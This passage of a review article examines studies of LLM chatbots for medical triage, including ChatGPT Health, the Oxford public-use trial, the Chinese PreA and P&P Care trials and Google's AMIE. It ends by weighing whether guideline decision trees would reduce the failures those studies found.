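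Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had to withdraw a general claim from an earlier version of their paper, which concluded that natural conversation restored the models' performance. In that experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma case in all 25 free-text answers but in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter. The effect reversed with the original vignettes.

The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. But the criticism doesn't show that the chatbot is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they stopped after one message, so nobody knows whether the models would have given the right advice once the patient had replied. They recommend a test with scripted answers to the model's questions, which would suit a tree-guided chatbot well because its questions are known in advance.

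### Other triage tests

Newer models still miss some emergencies. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported on three models that each gave 150 answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. Of each model's 50 answers to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, meaning that they advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Severe under-triage was rarer, at 2%, 6% and 10% respectively. These rates are rough because each is based on only 50 answers.

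*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, from October 2026, is more encouraging. Six models chose the right level of care 89.11% of the time and generally recognised emergencies. They more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be watched at home. However, half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

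Chatbots can also compare well with staff. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence* compared ratings by two chatbots and by nurses with physicians' ratings of about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians on 76.1% of the children, while nurses agreed on 53.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. Agreement with a physician isn't the same as a good outcome, but the result suggests that staff make mistakes too.

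### When members of the public asked the questions

The Oxford-led experiment by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence on what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot. In late 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom each imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. For each one, they chose among five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Physicians had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

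The researchers randomly assigned the participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. None of the chatbots followed a decision tree. Command R+ retrieved material from the open internet before it answered, and the other two had no retrieval.

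The models did much better alone than with people:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

By contrast, participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well on the level of care and better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. Command R+ could search the internet, but its users also did no better than the control group.

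On average, the model mentioned a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when it read the full scenario, but in only 69% when a participant described it. Participants wrote down a relevant condition at the end in less than 35% of cases. So more of the decline came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

Participants would have chosen the right level of care only about 56% of the time even if they had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, because that was the models' own average accuracy. Better communication could have raised participants' accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points, but most of the errors came from the models' own wrong answers.

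The researchers read 30 transcripts to see where the conversations went wrong. In 16, the participant left important information out of the first message, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care, which was correct, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

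The models also made mistakes that were mostly unrelated to missing symptoms. Some focused on one unimportant term in a message. One gave a participant part of an American telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. The conditions in participants' final lists were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%, so people were poor at picking out the right suggestion. Yet participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. A developer therefore shouldn't take users' approval as evidence that the advice worked.

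The three models are now old. A newer one would probably choose the right level of care more often and might ask better questions, but it is less certain that people would understand and follow its advice better.

### Trials in Chinese hospitals and communities

The PreA trial tested a chatbot with people seeking care. The chatbot, PreA, questions patients before they see a specialist, suggests one to three possible diagnoses, and writes a report for the doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues built it on GPT-4o mini with the help of patients and health workers. Their paper, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), describes prompts and software agents but no retrieval or decision tree.

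At two hospitals in western China, the team randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The main comparison was between patients who used PreA alone and those who didn't use it:

| Outcome | Without PreA | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
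| Patients' rating of how easy it was to communicate (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Doctors' rating of how much the report helped (out of 5) | 1.73 | 3.69 |

Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that patients could use the chatbot by themselves. Doctors in the trial also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it (28.5 compared with 24.8), and their patients did not wait longer.

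In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) considers the shorter consultations the most reliable result, because the people who gave the ratings knew whether the patient had used PreA. The doctors' rating was also easy to improve, since the control group's report contained only age and sex. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so some of the time doctors saved was shifted to patients.

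The evidence on the quality of PreA's advice is favourable but limited. PreA's reports matched the doctors' notes for about two-thirds of histories and diagnoses and for 71% of recommended tests. They disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases, and the rest had no notes to compare. But the doctors had read the report before writing their notes, so the agreement was not an independent check. Tao and colleagues checked for copying and found that a trained classifier couldn't tell these doctors' notes from the control group's.

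Basu also points out that the trial did not measure adverse events, repeat visits or diagnostic accuracy against an independent standard. A specialist saw every patient soon after they used the chatbot and could correct its mistakes. The PreA trial is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can take a useful history, but it does not show whether patients would be safe acting on the chatbot's suggestions alone.

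Before the trial, Tao and colleagues also trained a version of PreA on recorded consultations from local clinics. In tests with 300 simulated patients, that version failed to offer a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and a needed test in 39%. It had learned the shortcuts that hurried doctors take, which is an argument for taking a chatbot's questions from guidelines instead of transcripts of ordinary practice.

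A related trial took place in communities instead of hospitals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested P&P Care, another chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, with 2,113 people across 11 Chinese provinces. It was designed around simple language and voice input. Everyone used the chatbot, but half first watched short videos on how to use it. Those people wrote more and scored higher for awareness of their health needs (2.95 compared with 2.34). No group received ordinary care, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot was better than that.

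The team reports that all of P&P Care's replies in the trial, across more than 21,000 conversational turns, were safe and free of hallucinations. Lenient grading may partly explain this result, since hallucination rates depend heavily on who counts them, as the surgeons and the automatic judge in the mouth-cancer study showed. In the pilot, only four in ten people in mountainous areas completed a consultation before engineers adapted the software to poor connections.

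Other evidence is less directly about chatbots that advise patients without a clinician. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial at 16 facilities in Kenya in which the model supported clinicians. The TriageMD results reported by Becker's Hospital Review came from simulations, and TriageMD's researchers envision clinicians reviewing the conversations and stepping in when necessary.

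### AMIE: retrieved guidelines without a tree

Google's AMIE provides the strongest case for giving a model whole guidelines and letting it decide what to do. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes a version that plans a patient's care over several visits. One part of the system talks to the patient while another searches for guidelines and writes the plan. The planner first drafts four plans without the guidelines. It then combines the drafts into a final plan, using the full text of the retrieved guidelines in its prompt. Each item in the plan can cite the guideline that supports it.

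The developers first tested the planner on 20 scenarios. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that the search found more than 90% of the guidelines that the scenarios' writers had listed, and that retrieval improved the plans. The plans were even better with the search results than with only the listed guidelines, so some of the extra documents evidently helped. An automatic judge compared the plans, and the developers acknowledge that such judges tend to favour machine-written text.

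The main study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios, with actors playing the patients. Specialists rated the results without knowing who had produced them. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), the preprint of the study, reports that AMIE's plans were non-inferior to the doctors', meaning not worse by more than a set margin, and that they followed guidelines more closely at all three visits. Nature Asia adds that AMIE recommended more precise tests and treatments and did better than the doctors on difficult questions about medicines. It also reports that the researchers think AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care.

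This challenges the tree-guided design, because a strong model with good guidelines matched doctors without anyone converting the guidelines into trees. The scenarios somewhat favoured AMIE, though, because the researchers designed them around guidance from NICE and the BMJ, the same kind of material that AMIE retrieves. Following a guideline closely also isn't always best. According to the preprint, experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do.

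AMIE can also overlook an urgent question in an otherwise thorough plan. In one published example, an invented patient had a rare tumour that can cause dangerously high blood pressure. AMIE's plan included the right hormone tests and a follow-up appointment in one to two weeks, but the developers acknowledge that it could have explicitly considered whether the patient was already in a blood-pressure crisis. A triage tree would normally put that question first, although a designer could add a red-flag check to a system like AMIE.

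AMIE has also talked with real patients before their urgent care appointments at an American academic medical centre. Safety supervisors watched every conversation and never had to step in, and blinded reviewers found its plans similar in quality to the doctors'. The study had no comparison group, and the patients discussed the possible diagnoses with their own clinicians afterwards, so it supports only supervised use.

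A later version can hold video consultations. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient actors rated it about as highly as doctors for politeness and listening, and higher for assessing their condition (0.91 compared with 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1). It also put them more at ease than the text version did. These ratings reflect how the consultation felt to the actors and don't measure whether the advice was safe.

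### Why advice fails, and whether a tree would help

Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, divides the failures in the Oxford study into human ones, such as giving incomplete information, and model ones, such as fixing on a single term. A designer also needs to know which part of the system could have prevented each failure. None of these studies tested a tree-guided chatbot, so the following judgements are inferences from how the failures happened:

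| Cause | Likely effect of a retrieved tree | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Prevents much of it | The tree lacks the question that matters |
| Wrong urgency | Prevents it where the tree has a clear threshold | Mild complaints may get advice that is too urgent |
| Invented facts | Prevents them in fixed advice | The patient asks something the tree doesn't cover |
| Good advice misunderstood or ignored | Leaves most of it | Long questioning or unexplained advice could make it worse |

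A tree seems most likely to help with **missing information**. The participant whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room had left out one fact, that the headache was sudden. A good headache tree would ask about that near the start. The search wouldn't have needed a complete history to find that tree, because the word "headache" already points to it. But choosing the wrong tree could make matters worse. The video lessons in the P&P Care trial suggest another approach, which is to teach people what to tell the chatbot.

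**Wrong urgency** has several causes, and a tree would affect them differently. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign but then gave reasons not to act on it. If a tree included the question "Has your inhaler failed to help after several uses?" and "yes" led to emergency care, a controller would follow that route without reconsidering the warning sign. A friend's reassurance wouldn't change the route either, unless the model mistook it for the patient's answer. If a patient answered "yes" to a direct question about suicidal thoughts, code could show the helpline every time, whether or not the message included normal blood tests.

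But a tree can't determine the right threshold. The physicians disagreed about the asthma patient, and a tree would apply one side's view to everyone. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that urgency in the missed emergencies depended on how the illness was developing. A tree would catch these emergencies only if it included a question about whether the symptoms were getting worse, or an instruction telling the patient when to check again.

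A decision tree could easily increase over-triage. The least urgent leaf in the invented breathlessness tree is a routine appointment, so the tree would over-triage everyone who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health over-triaged such cases in 65% of its responses. The tree's writers can avoid this by including a leaf for self-care, but they have to be willing to tell some patients that they don't need a doctor.

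A chatbot can give good advice and still **invent facts** to explain it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health chose the right level of care in 84.6% of cases, the best result in their test, but 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. A patient might take the right action that day and remember a false reason for it the next time. With a tree for the right country, sending the leaf word for word would prevent both false reasons and wrong emergency numbers. The model could still invent facts if the patient asks "Why?" and it answers from its training.

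The hardest failure for a decision tree to fix is when **people misunderstand or ignore good advice**. The Oxford participants had to choose between several suggestions, and a triage tree would remove that source of confusion because it ends in a single instruction. The patient can still decide that the instruction is excessive, or be unable to follow it.

A triage tree might make people less likely to follow good advice. Among P&P Care users who found the chatbot more useful than their usual care, about 68% valued its initial diagnosis, more than any other feature. A triage tree doesn't give a diagnosis, so someone told to see a doctor within a day, with no explanation, may ask another chatbot that offers one and a more reassuring answer. Clinicians could add a short reason to each leaf without naming a disease, such as "Breathlessness with swollen ankles needs an examination soon".

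Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on a language model's medical advice regardless of its quality. People may trust the advice more if the chatbot tells them it comes from an official guideline, even when the search has chosen the wrong decision tree.

Only a test with people can show which of these effects is larger. The Oxford team has published its ten scenarios and its data, so a developer could repeat the experiment and add a group that uses a tree-guided chatbot. The most informative results would be how many people reached a leaf, how often the leaf was right, and how many then chose the recommended level of care.
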